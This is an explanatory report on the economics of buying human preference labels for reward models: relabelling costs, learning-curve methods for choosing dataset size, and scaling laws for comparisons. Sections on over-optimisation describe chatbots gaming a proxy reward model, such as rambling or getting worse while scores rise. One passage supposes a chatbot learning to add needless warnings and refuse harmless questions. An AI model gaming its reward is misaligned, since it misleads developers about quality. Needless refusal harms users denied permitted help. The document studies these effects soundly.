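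| Conversations | Fixed cost per conversation | Rater pay | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $540.00 | $1.54 | $541.54 |
| 10,000 | $54.00 | $1.54 | $55.54 |
| 38,961 (actual) | $13.86 | $1.54 | $15.40 |
| 100,000 | $5.40 | $1.54 | $6.94 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.54 | $1.54 | $2.08 |

The real fall would be less steep, because part of the $540,000 went to running models during the conversations, and that expense grows with the number of conversations.

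Only the marginal cost matters when deciding whether to buy another batch. A developer with 38,961 conversations might stop if they expected the next one to cost the average of $15.40, when it would cost little more than $1.54. The average cost is useful earlier, when deciding whether to start a collection or use somebody else's data.

The marginal cost can also rise, because the best raters may be fully booked and a growing collection may need another team of inspectors. Longer comparisons cost more. Meta's average example grew enough during the Llama 2 project to raise its price by 84% if a vendor charged by length.

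### Relabelling when the policy changes

A safety label records a judgement under a particular policy. If the developer later decides to answer questions about drug doses that it used to refuse, some old labels will train the model to do the wrong thing. Labels in image collections need much less updating, because whether a photo shows a cat doesn't depend on a policy.

Ji and colleagues had a similar problem with BeaverTails before the dataset was finished. Researchers and raters disagreed about what counted as a harmless answer to a harmful prompt, and a large part of the ranking data became unusable after it had been paid for. The researchers blamed criteria that were too simple.

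Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons and a policy change affects 8% of them. The developer can reuse the prompts and answers, so it pays only for new judgements. In the earlier example, each judgement cost $4.80 before any labels were discarded. At that price, relabelling the 8,000 affected comparisons costs $38,400. If nobody recorded which type of harm each prompt involved, raters might have to go through the whole collection again, which would cost $480,000. Avoiding that expense is one reason to buy harm-category labels.

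With two such changes a year, upkeep costs about 77 cents per comparison per year, or $2.30 over three years. The developer must also rewrite the guidelines and retrain the raters each time, which adds to the fixed costs. Upkeep grows with the size of the collection, so a developer that expects its policy to change should include upkeep in the cost of every new label.

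## How data mining chooses a training-set size

To decide how many labels to buy, a developer has to forecast how much the next batch will improve the model. Researchers in data mining, the search for useful patterns in large collections of records, have worked on this since the 1990s, mostly with classifiers that sort records into a few known classes. At first they treated labels as free and tried to save computer time, but later they put a price on each example.

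### Progressive sampling

Suppose a company holds a million labelled records, and training on all of them would take days. Progressive sampling means training on a small random sample first, then on larger ones, until more data stops helping. Provost, Jensen and Oates (1999), in *Efficient Progressive Sampling*, define a schedule as a list of increasing sample sizes, none larger than the dataset. The procedure has four steps:

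1. Draw a random sample of the first size on the schedule.
2. Train a classifier on it and measure its accuracy on records kept out of training.
3. Check whether accuracy has converged, meaning that it has levelled off.
4. If it hasn't, enlarge the sample to the next size and train again.

John and Langley published an earlier version in 1996 that added a fixed number of records each time. Provost and colleagues multiplied the sample size instead, because fixed steps can take far too many runs when a large sample is needed. Reaching 12,800 records in steps of 100 takes 128 training runs, while doubling from 100 takes eight.

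Doubling is also cheap in total. If training time is proportional to the number of records, a schedule that starts at k records and doubles i times costs

k + 2k + 4k + … + 2^i × k = (2^(i+1) − 1) × k

which is less than twice the cost of the last run, 2^i × k. In the example, the eight runs process 25,500 records between them, against 12,800 in the last run alone. With steps of 100 the total would be 825,600, more than 64 times the last run.

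Training time often grows faster than the number of records, so the early runs take an even smaller share of the total time. Weiss and Tian (2007), in *Maximizing classifier utility when there are data acquisition and modeling costs*, cite measurements for C4.5, a popular decision-tree program, in which training time grew as n^1.22 to n^1.38, where n is the number of records. At the higher exponent, a long series of runs that doubles the number of records each time takes about 1.6 times as long as its last run alone.

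The drawback is that the schedule can overshoot. If accuracy levels off at 6,500 records, a sample of 6,400 is slightly too small, and the next one is 12,800. The whole schedule takes nearly four times as much computation as a single run on 6,500 records.

*The Learning-Curve Sampling Method Applied to Model-Based Clustering* (Meek, Thiesson and Heckerman, 2002) describes the two main ways to check for convergence. John and Langley extrapolated the learning curve to estimate the accuracy from the full dataset, and stopped when the current accuracy was close enough to that estimate. Provost and colleagues trained on several sample sizes near the latest one, fitted a straight line through the results, and stopped when its slope was close to zero. This gives a good estimate of the slope, but the extra training runs take significant time.

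Progressive sampling was designed to save computing on data that somebody already has. *Predicting sample size required for classification performance* (Figueroa, Zeng-Treitler and colleagues, 2012) points out that the method assumes an unlimited supply of labelled examples. A developer who buys labels pays for computing on every training run but pays for each label only once, because the labels in one sample can be reused in the next. Small steps therefore add to the computing bill but require no extra labels, whereas overshooting wastes labels. In the example above, doubling would buy 6,300 labels too many, at a cost of $37,800 if each label costs $6, as in the earlier worked example.

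### Putting a price on each example

Weiss and Tian add up what a classifier costs over its working life:

total cost = n × C_tr + T × C_time + e × S × C_err

Here n is the number of training examples and C_tr is the price of each. T is the computer time and C_time is its price per unit. The last term is the cost of mistakes, which is the error rate e multiplied by the number of new cases S that the classifier will sort and the cost C_err of one mistake.

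*Maximizing Classifier Utility when Training Data is Costly* (Weiss and Tian, 2006) gives an example from the Adult dataset that leaves out the cost of computer time. Training on 1,500 examples gave an error rate of 15.8%. The examples cost 1 unit each, so they cost 1,500 units. With 100 cases to sort and a cost of 1,000 units per mistake, the mistakes cost 15,800 units, which brings the total to 17,300.

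At those prices, removing one percentage point of error is worth 1,000 examples. On the same dataset, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 85.9% as the training set grew from 4,500 to 15,960 examples, or about 12,700 examples per point. The extra examples would cost more than they saved for a classifier with 100 cases to sort. They would break even at about 1,300 cases, because the total cost of mistakes grows with the number of cases while the cost of training data stays fixed.

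In the 2007 paper, Weiss and Tian trained C4.5 on 12 datasets of 1,000 to 581,012 examples. They first used the whole learning curve to find the cheapest training-set size at many different relative prices of error and examples. On the largest, a forest-cover dataset, the cheapest size was 185,000 examples when a percentage point of error was worth 50,000 examples. Using all the data was cheapest only when a point was worth far more, such as a million examples.

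They then simulated a buyer who can't see the rest of the curve. The buyer adds examples in batches and stops the first time the total cost rises, so it always buys at least one batch too many. When computer time was free, a schedule of mostly equal batches usually came within 10% of the lowest possible cost, and doubling generally did worse. On a protein dataset, with a point of error worth 5,000 examples, equal batches cost 10.7% more than the optimum and doubling cost 191.9% more. Doubling did better when both computer time and mistakes were expensive, because it reached a large training set in fewer runs.

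A real buyer would probably do less well than the simulated one. Weiss and Tian set aside a quarter of each dataset for testing (about 145,000 labelled examples for forest cover) and did not count its cost. They also averaged the accuracy at each size over 5 to 100 runs on different random samples. Even so, chance dips in accuracy sometimes made the equal-batch buyer stop too soon, and a buyer with only one sample would see more of these dips.

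Meek and colleagues instead decide before each step whether to continue, weighing the expected gain in accuracy against the expected running time rather than money. They stop when the gain no longer justifies the time. Their task was clustering, which groups similar records without using labels. To compare time with accuracy, they suggest asking how long the user would wait for a 1% improvement.

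The method forecasts the gain from the next doubling of the training set by assuming that it will equal the gain from the last one. In the study's data, each doubling helped about as much as the one before or slightly less, so the method tends to stop late.

The method was tested on two sets of website visits and one of US census records, each with about 0.6 to 2.5 million records. On the census data, it stopped at 80,000 records, achieved 99.8% of the improvement available from the full dataset and finished 25 times faster. Some versions of the method chose 160,000 census records when 40,000 would have been best. The extra 120,000 records added a few minutes of computing, but they would have cost $720,000 if each had needed a $6 label.

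### Forecasting the learning curve

A buyer who stops only when the total cost starts to rise has already bought too much data. The buyer can instead fit a formula to the first few points of the learning curve and calculate where to stop. In *Improving Data Mining Utility with Projective Sampling*, Last (2009) fitted one function to the start of the learning curve and another to the start of the running-time curve, then calculated the training-set size with the lowest total cost. On various benchmark datasets, fitting the curves to only a few points could make the whole process cheaper than common progressive sampling methods.

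Most researchers use an inverse power law:

e(n) = e0 + b × n^(−α)

The floor e0 is the error that would remain with unlimited data, b sets the scale, and α controls how quickly the error falls. *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law* (Frey and Fisher, 1999) used this approach to project how much data a decision tree needs to reach an acceptable error rate.

The fitted curve in *Addressing the Challenge of Defining Valid Proteomic Biomarkers and Classifiers*, a paper on medical tests that measure proteins, is a useful example:

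e(n) = 0.02 + 1.052 × n^(−0.597)

Solving for n gives 75 samples for an error rate of 10%, about 390 for 5% and about 2,440 for 3%. No number of samples would reach the floor of 2%. A buyer who sets a target close to the floor could therefore pay for many labels, and a small mistake in estimating the floor would greatly change the number needed.

Figueroa and colleagues tested how many labelled examples are needed to forecast a classifier's accuracy on larger training sets. They used two sets of sentences about smoking from hospital discharge summaries and one set of artificial waveforms. They trained a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) on batches of 16 examples, chosen either at random or by active learning, which selects the examples expected to improve the classifier most. When they fitted the power law, they gave later points more weight because accuracy on larger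 samples better predicts accuracy on still larger ones.

Across 568 fits, bringing the average forecasting error below one percentage point took between 80 and 560 labels, depending on the dataset and the method of choosing examples. Giving later points more weight helped. For randomly chosen sentences in the first smoking dataset, it cut the average error from 2.0 to 1.15 points, although the worst forecast still missed by more than 11 points.

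Those numbers don't include all the labels used for forecasting. Each test set had another 1,000 or 2,500 labelled examples, so a forecast from 80 training labels used more than 1,000 in total. Figueroa and colleagues also averaged each point over 100 repeats of the experiment. A buyer with only 80 labels could train on different subsets of them, but that would remove less of the noise.

The power law can also fit poorly at small sample sizes. The developers of *scClassify*, a tool that identifies cell types, ran into this problem and switched to a formula with separate curves for small and large samples. The right size also depends on the classifier. In *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, which covers 16 medical datasets, the performance of logistic regression (a simple statistical model) typically levelled off with much less data than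 that of more complex methods. A forecast made with one model may therefore be badly wrong for another.

*Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn, 2018) defines the total cost as the error rate plus γ for each label, with γ measured in units of error. It then assigns a probability to each of many possible learning curves, including two that flatten slowly and one that falls exponentially, rather than choosing a single curve.

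When a new label arrives, they first check whether the current classifier predicts it correctly and use the result to update those probabilities. They then add the example to the training set. Because they use each label for both testing and training, they don't need to buy a separate test set. They stop when the expected fall in error from the next label is less than its price.

The stopping rule was tested on 569 breast-cancer records and 4,601 emails labelled as spam or not, using a classifier that combines 100 very simple yes-or-no rules. The benchmark was an ideal buyer who could see the test results and pick the cheapest stopping point. The stopping rule followed the ideal buyer fairly closely but usually stopped somewhat earlier. In most runs on the spam data, its extra cost was at most about half the ideal cost. On the much smaller breast-cancer dataset, the extra cost could be two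 to five times the ideal cost.

### The cost-optimal number of labels

If the power law does hold, the best number of labels follows from a short calculation. Let c be the price of a label and L the loss per unit of error, meaning the cost if the classifier got every case wrong. A company that will sort 100,000 messages and loses $10 on each mistake has an L of $1,000,000, so each percentage point of error costs it $10,000. The total cost of buying n labels is

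T(n) = c × n + L × (e0 + b × n^(−α))

At the minimum, one more label costs exactly as much as it saves. Differentiating with respect to n and setting the result to zero gives

c − L × b × α × n^(−α−1) = 0

and rearranging gives the best number of labels:

n* = (L × b × α / c)^(1 / (1 + α))

This is a minimum because each further label saves less than the one before, while its price stays the same. The floor e0 drops out because more labels can't reduce that part of the loss, and fixed costs drop out too.

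With α = 0.5, b = 1 and L = $1,000,000, n* is 500,000^(2/3), or about 6,300 labels, at $1 per label. At $10 per label, it is 50,000^(2/3), or about 1,360. The tenfold rise in price cuts the number of labels by a factor of about 4.6 but raises the labelling budget from $6,300 to about $13,600.

The exponent α also matters a good deal. This table keeps b = 1 and L = $1,000,000:

| α | Best number at $1 per label | Best number at $10 per label |
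|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16,300 | 2,780 |
| 0.5 | 6,300 | 1,360 |
| 0.7 | 2,740 | 710 |

The total cost changes slowly near the minimum. With α = 0.5 and labels at $1, the buyer spends $6,300 on labels and loses about $12,600 to errors above the floor, for a total of $18,900. Buying half as many labels raises that total by 11%, and buying twice as many raises it by 14%. A rough forecast is therefore good enough if the curve has roughly the right shape.

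The calculation also shows whether a buyer partway through a collection should continue. At the optimum, spending on labels equals α times the remaining loss above the floor. With α = 0.5, a buyer who has spent $2,000 on labels and still expects to lose $20,000 to avoidable errors should keep buying.

Weiss and Tian tried a similar calculation with a slightly different curve, fitted to the forest-cover data by trial and error. When a point of error is worth 50,000 examples, their formula gives about 243,000 examples, but they had found 185,000 to be cheapest. They fitted the whole learning curve, and a real buyer would have only the beginning of it. The formula also assumes a constant price per label, random sampling and a single measure of error, and all three assumptions may be false for safety data.

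### Choosing the mix when one class is rare or expensive

The formula gives a total without dividing it between classes. If 1% of transactions are fraudulent, a random sample of 6,300 will include only about 63 frauds, which may be too few to learn from.

In *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, Weiss and Provost (2003) trained C4.5 classifiers on 26 datasets, keeping the training-set size fixed and varying the rarer class's share from 2% to 95%. The best mix depended on how they measured success. For error rate, the natural mix generally worked well, but another mix was clearly better on 9 datasets. For AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of the rare class above a random member of the common one, an even split was among the best choices on 19 datasets.

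In one dataset, the task was to recognise the letter A, which made up 3.9% of the examples. Training on an even split instead of the natural mix raised the error rate from 2.8% to 5.4% but raised the AUC from 0.772 to 0.937. A buyer who mainly wants to catch the rare class should therefore buy more examples of that class than a random sample would contain.

Changing the mix also biases the classifier's estimate of how common each class is. If the natural ratio is one rare example to five common ones but the training set has equal numbers, the classifier should label a group of similar training examples as the rare class only if it contains more than five rare examples for every common one. With evenly split training sets, this correction reduced the error rate by a relative 10.6% on average.

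Trying all 13 mixes in the study would require almost twice as many examples as the final training set could use. Weiss and Provost therefore designed a method that collects examples gradually. It starts with 1/32 of the example budget and tries a wide range of mixes. It then repeatedly doubles the training set and tries a narrower range around the best mix so far, until the last round uses a single mix.

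The method uses every example it collects in the final training set, because the highest share of the rare class in each range it tries is at most twice the lowest. Suppose the final set has 1,600 examples, of which 15%, or 240, are rare. The previous round had 800 examples and might have tried shares from 10% to 20%. It needed at most 160 rare examples (20% of 800), and all of them fit into the final set.

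Weiss and Provost tested the method on seven datasets, measuring both error rate and AUC. They compared it with the simple rule of using the natural mix for error rate and an even split for AUC. Their method did better in 10 of the 14 comparisons and tied in the other four. Many of the gains were small, so the simple rule is a reasonable choice for a buyer who doesn't want to run the search.

The method assumes that examples of both classes cost the same, although Weiss and Provost say it could handle unequal prices. The formula for n* shows roughly how to adjust for them. Suppose that the error on each class depends only on the number of examples of that class, with the same b and α = 0.5 for both, and that errors on both classes cause equal loss. If examples of one class cost ten times as much, the buyer should get about 4.6 times as many of the cheaper class, which leaves the expensive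 class with 18% of the total. If errors on the expensive class also cause ten times as much loss, the two effects cancel out and an even split is best.

All of this requires the buyer to know each example's class before paying for it. A phone company knows the class if it stores fraudulent transactions separately. If a rater has to read each transaction to learn its class, and 99% are legitimate, finding one fraud takes 100 readings on average. The buyer then can't order a mix of classes directly and first needs some way to find likely frauds.

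### Badly behaved learning curves

Every method described so far relies on the learning curve falling steadily and flattening out. Viering and Loog's review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) collects cases where it does not, and concludes that no single formula fits all curves. Curves that break this pattern were fairly common in the database by Yan and colleagues.

The error can level off and then drop again as labels are added. A buyer who uses progressive sampling will stop at the first plateau, and a power law fitted to the early points will put the lowest achievable error there too. Either method will lead the buyer to conclude that more labels are useless, when the largest improvement may still be to come.

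The error can also rise to a peak before it falls. In a simple linear model, this can happen when the number of examples is close to the number of features, the measurements that describe each example. With 100 features and about 100 examples, the model has just enough freedom to fit every example exactly, including the noise. With many more examples it can no longer do so, and the noise tends to average out. A buyer who starts with 25 examples and keeps doubling might see the error fall at 50 and rise at 100, and then stop buying, even though 400 examples would have given a much better model. Averaging over repeated runs helps with chance dips in accuracy, but it doesn't help here because the average curve also has a peak.

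In some cases the error rises with more data and never comes back down. As an invented example, suppose a classifier stores the average position of each class on a line and assigns a new item to the class with the nearer average. All of class B is at 1. In class A, 80% of items are at 0 and 20% are at 10. The two classes are equally common.

With one training example from each class, there is an 80% chance that the example of A is at 0. The classifier then misclassifies only the As at 10, for an error rate of 10%. If the example is at 10 instead, it misclassifies all the As at 0, for an error rate of 40%. The expected error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. With unlimited data, the average of A settles at 2, which is further from 0 than B's average is. The classifier then assigns every A at 0 to class B, and the error rate stays at 40%.

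The labels in this example are all correct and the sampling is random. The classifier is too simple for the data, so the buyer should replace it before paying for more labels.

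## How reward models improve with more comparisons

A reward model is a kind of classifier, so it also has a learning curve, though researchers usually plot its accuracy rather than its error. They have published several of these curves since 2020. In most of them, accuracy keeps rising up to the largest dataset tested, but each additional percentage point takes many more comparisons than the one before.

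### The early curves

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taught OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8 points.

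Each doubling of the number of comparisons adds 1.1 points of accuracy but costs twice as much as the one before. At $6 a label, going from 32,000 to 64,000 comparisons costs $192,000, and the next doubling costs $384,000. If the trend continued, raising accuracy five points above its level at 64,000 comparisons would take about 1.5 million comparisons in total. The trend can't continue forever, because raters disagree with each other. A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single human.

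Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found a roughly log-linear trend, with each doubling of the number of comparisons adding about the same amount of accuracy. Their reward models saw each comparison only once, so a single training run gave the whole learning curve. The trend was more regular when they trained on only helpful or only harmless comparisons than on a mixture of the two. The curves were more complicated on some other data, including the OpenAI summaries.

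Meta's reward models for Llama 2 were still improving with more data when collection stopped at 1.4 million comparisons in 2023. The larger reward models did better than the smaller ones trained on the same data.

A larger reward model can therefore be an alternative to more labels. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested reward models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that write their verdicts as text, and used each to train a 4-billion-parameter chatbot. Larger reward models generally produced better chatbots, even when the reward model was bigger than the chatbot. In one version of the experiment, though, the 8-billion-parameter reward model slightly beat the 14-billion-parameter one.

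### A gold reward model in place of raters

Accuracy on held-out comparisons is only an indirect measure of what a developer wants, which is a better chatbot. Measuring the chatbot directly at many dataset sizes would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost with a gold reward model, a large reward model that stands in for the raters. Their experiment had four steps:

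1. A language model writes pairs of answers to a wide range of prompts.
2. The gold reward model, with 6 billion parameters, scores both answers, and the answer with the higher score counts as preferred.
3. The researchers train a smaller reward model, called the proxy, on these labels.
4. They optimise a chatbot against the proxy and use the gold reward model to score the result.

The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The team made 100,000 comparisons and kept 10% of them for testing.

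With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Above that level, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

Gao and colleagues tested whether proxies trained on small datasets did worse only because their training runs were shorter. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't change the gold score at all, while training once on four times as many comparisons gave a substantially better result. A developer who is short of comparisons therefore can't make up for it by repeating the ones they have.

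The figure of 2,000 is less certain than the result about repetition. Gao and colleagues found no clear difference between large and small models, but they note that this contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings, so it may be an artefact of their set-up. They also used models from the GPT-3 generation. In a 2026 experiment with newer models, described below, one smooth curve closely fitted the results from 600 comparisons upwards, which is evidence against a general threshold at 2,000. It is still sensible to treat a pilot of a few hundred comparisons as a test of the instructions and the vendor, because a poor reward model at that size would not show that more data is useless.

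### When more comparisons do little or harm

The gain from doubling the number of comparisons depends heavily on the dataset. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on increasingly large subsets of four public datasets. PKU-SafeRLHF had the highest average gain, at 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling, and was the slowest to level off. Reaching 95% of the final accuracy took at least half of PKU-SafeRLHF, but only 10–25% of Anthropic's helpful and harmless data.

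A reward model at 95% of its final accuracy has made less than 95% of its possible progress, because random guessing already scores 50%. If the final accuracy is 70%, for example, 95% of that is 66.5%, so the model has gained 16.5 of the 20 points between guessing and its final accuracy. The remaining 3.5 points are more than a sixth of the possible progress.

Shen and colleagues also tested the reward models on RewardBench, a general set of tests that includes chat, reasoning and safety. More data often didn't improve the scores and sometimes lowered them. The choice of dataset mattered more. PKU-SafeRLHF was best for safety at every sample size, and 10,000 examples from it outperformed 140,000 from Anthropic's data. A developer who tests only on held-out data from its own collection could keep buying comparisons that don't improve the reward model on the requests the developer is worried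 about.

Even at a far larger scale, the benefit of more data depends on the kind of test. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using visitors' votes as the preferences. On tests of spotting deliberately flawed answers, such as a well-written answer that misses the question, errors fell steadily with more data. On questions with a correct answer, mainly the larger models improved. Tests of people's or models' subjective preferences showed no clear trend.

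Those votes cost nothing to collect. Training reward models on them first improved the models' performance after fine-tuning on 7,000, 100,000 or 800,000 human preference samples, and the benefit was larger with fewer samples. A developer with a small budget could try this before paying for another batch of comparisons.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found weak returns in the last stage of training, when the chatbot learns from the reward model's scores, though it is sometimes cited as evidence that human feedback itself has weak returns. The researchers gave the chatbot more than 200,000 prompts at this stage. Its results on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly and then levelled off, although the reward model's scores kept rising. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that adding more newly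 collected prompts at the same stage made the results worse.

Hou and colleagues found that their reward model kept improving with more data, up to 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each. For a dataset of a given size, more questions with fewer solutions each worked better than the reverse, and the improvement was nearly linear in the number of questions. Their solutions were either right or wrong, so safety comparisons may behave differently. Still, the result is a good reason to use the next batch of labels on new prompts before collecting more answers to old ones.

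### Why too much optimisation makes a model worse

A reward model's score can keep rising while the chatbot gets worse, which is called over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues showed this by training several versions of their summariser, each pushed harder towards a high score, and asking human raters to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse, and eventually raters preferred the summaries that the reward model scored lower.

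Anthropic saw the beginnings of the same problem with data that included harmlessness comparisons. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a chatbot against the first. The two reward models gave the chatbot similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the first scored it higher than the second did. Any developer can run this check without buying more labels, although each reward model is trained on only half the data.

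Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to the rise and fall. The simpler one is for best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks one:

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Here R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The coefficient α describes how fast the gain rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

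Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from about 22,000 answers raises d to 3 and lowers the gain to 0.75. The reward model would give the answers chosen from the larger set higher scores, even though they are worse.

The first of two main reasons for this is error in the scores. The top-scoring answer out of thousands is probably good, but error has probably also raised its score. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the apparent gain is real. Such error would slow the improvement but not reverse it.

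The reversal comes mostly from answers unlike any in the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the chatbot will learn to ramble. Safety data could cause a similar problem. If the answer with more warnings nearly always won in a small set of comparisons, a chatbot optimised hard on them might attach warnings to everything and refuse harmless questions. More comparisons would help if they included cases where an answer with needless warnings lost.

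Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to better gold scores and less over-optimisation. But they found no clean formula for how α and β depended on the amount of data, so a developer can't use their results to predict how much more optimisation doubling the comparisons would allow.

### A law for the number of comparisons

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed an answer, starting with a simplified model of the whole process.

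Imagine a very large stock of possible answers. Each has a true reward, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes each answer suitable with probability p. The developer buys M comparisons between pairs of answers, and has to choose the pairs before knowing which answers are good or which prompt will come up. (Choosing new pairs in the light of earlier results falls outside the model.)

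Before training, the chatbot picks among the suitable answers without regard to their reward, so it earns μ on average. After training it can use the comparisons, but its average divergence from the starting model can be at most K. If Δ is the gain in average reward, then

Δ ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where log is the natural logarithm and min means the smaller of the two quantities. Either the limit on optimisation or the number of comparisons holds back the gain, and relaxing the other one doesn't help.

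The proof deals with the two limits separately. For K, it uses a standard inequality about how far an average can move when one probability distribution replaces another. For any positive number t, this gives

Δ ≤ K/t + t × σ²/2

The first term falls as t grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. The developer has learned nothing about answers outside the comparisons, so picking one of them earns μ on average, the same as before training. Of the answers in the comparisons, at most 2pM on average suit the prompt. The chatbot can at best pick the best of these, and it would need to know their exact rewards to do that.

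The last step is to bound how good the best of several random draws can be. For a normal distribution, the best of 10 draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24. The expected maximum of N draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N). The full bound also has a 1 added inside the logarithm, to allow for the possibility that no compared answer is suitable.

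Aouad and colleagues also describe a way to choose comparisons that comes near the upper limit. With M comparisons, the developer picks about √(2M) answers and compares every pair, so 5,000 comparisons are enough to rank 100 answers completely. When M and K are large, the gain from this method is at least the upper limit divided by about √2. The same holds when the labels are noisy, although it takes more comparisons for the noise to average out.

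### Testing the law from 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues then tested the law in an updated version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. A chatbot wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of real conversations, and the researchers paired the answers to make 300 comparisons per prompt.

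The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they tried many values of n in best-of-n sampling and recorded the highest average gold score. They then fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M), with four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the results that each curve accounts for, for four of the ten settings. For the rows with noisy labels, they sampled each label from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of the labels.

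| Proxy | Labels | Optimisation | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Idealised reinforcement learning | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment clearly rules out gains proportional to M or √M, but √log M and log M fit almost equally well. With noisy labels, log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies but found no reliable difference for the smallest.

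A buyer can mostly ignore the difference between the √log M and log M curves. If both pass through the same results at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, increasing to 3 million would add 30% of the gain between those two points under √log M and 37% under log M.

A bigger problem for a buyer is that the researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Raters who write a new prompt for every few comparisons produce a much more varied dataset. Hou and colleagues' result suggests that the reward model would learn more from such a dataset, but nobody has shown that its curve has the same shape. The researchers also used the gold score to find the best n for each proxy. A developer without a gold reward model might choose an n that is too low or too high and get less from the same data.

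### What each tenfold purchase buys

Leaving out the constants, the law makes the gain proportional to √ln M. This table shows what happens when a developer repeatedly multiplies its collection by ten, at $6 per label:

| Comparisons | √ln M | Increase | Cost of the extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.53 | – | – |
| 6,000 | 2.95 | 0.42 | $32,400 |
| 60,000 | 3.32 | 0.37 | $324,000 |
| 600,000 | 3.65 | 0.33 | $3,240,000 |

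Each tenfold increase in comparisons costs ten times as much as the previous one and improves the reward model slightly less. The third increase therefore yields less than a hundredth as much improvement per dollar as the first.

The law also changes the calculation of the best number of labels. Let V be the value in dollars of raising √ln M by 1, and c the price of a label. One more label raises √ln M by about 1/(2M√ln M), so the developer should stop when

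M × √ln M = V / (2c)

If V is $1,000,000, the best number of labels is about 26,100 at a price of $6 each, but about 2,950 if the price is $60. The tenfold rise in price cuts the number of labels by a factor of nearly nine, compared with 4.6 for the power law with α = 0.5 in the previous section. Total spending rises only from about $157,000 to $177,000. A developer who believes the law can therefore set the budget first, based on the value of a better model, and then divide it by the price per label to get the number to buy.

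### Matching the optimisation to the data

The two limits in the bound are equal when K = log(1 + 2pM). If K is lower, the developer has paid for comparisons that the chatbot can't fully use. If K is higher, the extra freedom brings no further gain in theory, because an ideal reward model would account for its uncertainty. Real reward models don't do this reliably, so the extra freedom leads to over-optimisation.

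If p is 0.01, the two limits meet at K = 4.8 with 6,000 comparisons and at K = 7.1 with 60,000. Each tenfold increase in comparisons adds about 2.3 to K. In best-of-n sampling, these values of K correspond to choosing from about 330 and 3,300 answers, so n can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

Developers shouldn't use these numbers as settings, because p is a simplified measure of how far comparisons on one prompt help with another, and nobody knows its value for a real collection. K also means different things for different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. The practical approach is to save several versions of the chatbot during optimisation and pay raters to compare them, as Stiennon and colleagues did. With a larger collection, the best version should come somewhat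 later.

Gao and colleagues calculated that collecting comparisons in rounds also helps, though they did not test this. By their calculation, the final gold score rises by β × d × log k if a developer divides the same total amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. This assumes that every new reward model is as reliable as the first, which probably means buying a similar number of comparisons each time.

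### What carries over to safety comparisons

Some of this evidence comes from human judgements about safety. The roughly log-linear trend held for Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and Shen and colleagues found their steepest curves on a safety dataset. These results suggest that doubling a collection of tens of thousands of safety comparisons will still improve the reward model. Over-optimisation also appeared in Anthropic's mixed data.

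The threshold of 2,000 comparisons, the √log M law and the rule for K all come from general prompts and simulated raters. About a third of Aouad and colleagues' training prompts were about coding, and the researchers leave tests with human preferences and with training the chatbot to future work. A gold reward model gives every answer a consistent score, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may make the same mistakes as the proxies, which would make the proxies look better than they are.

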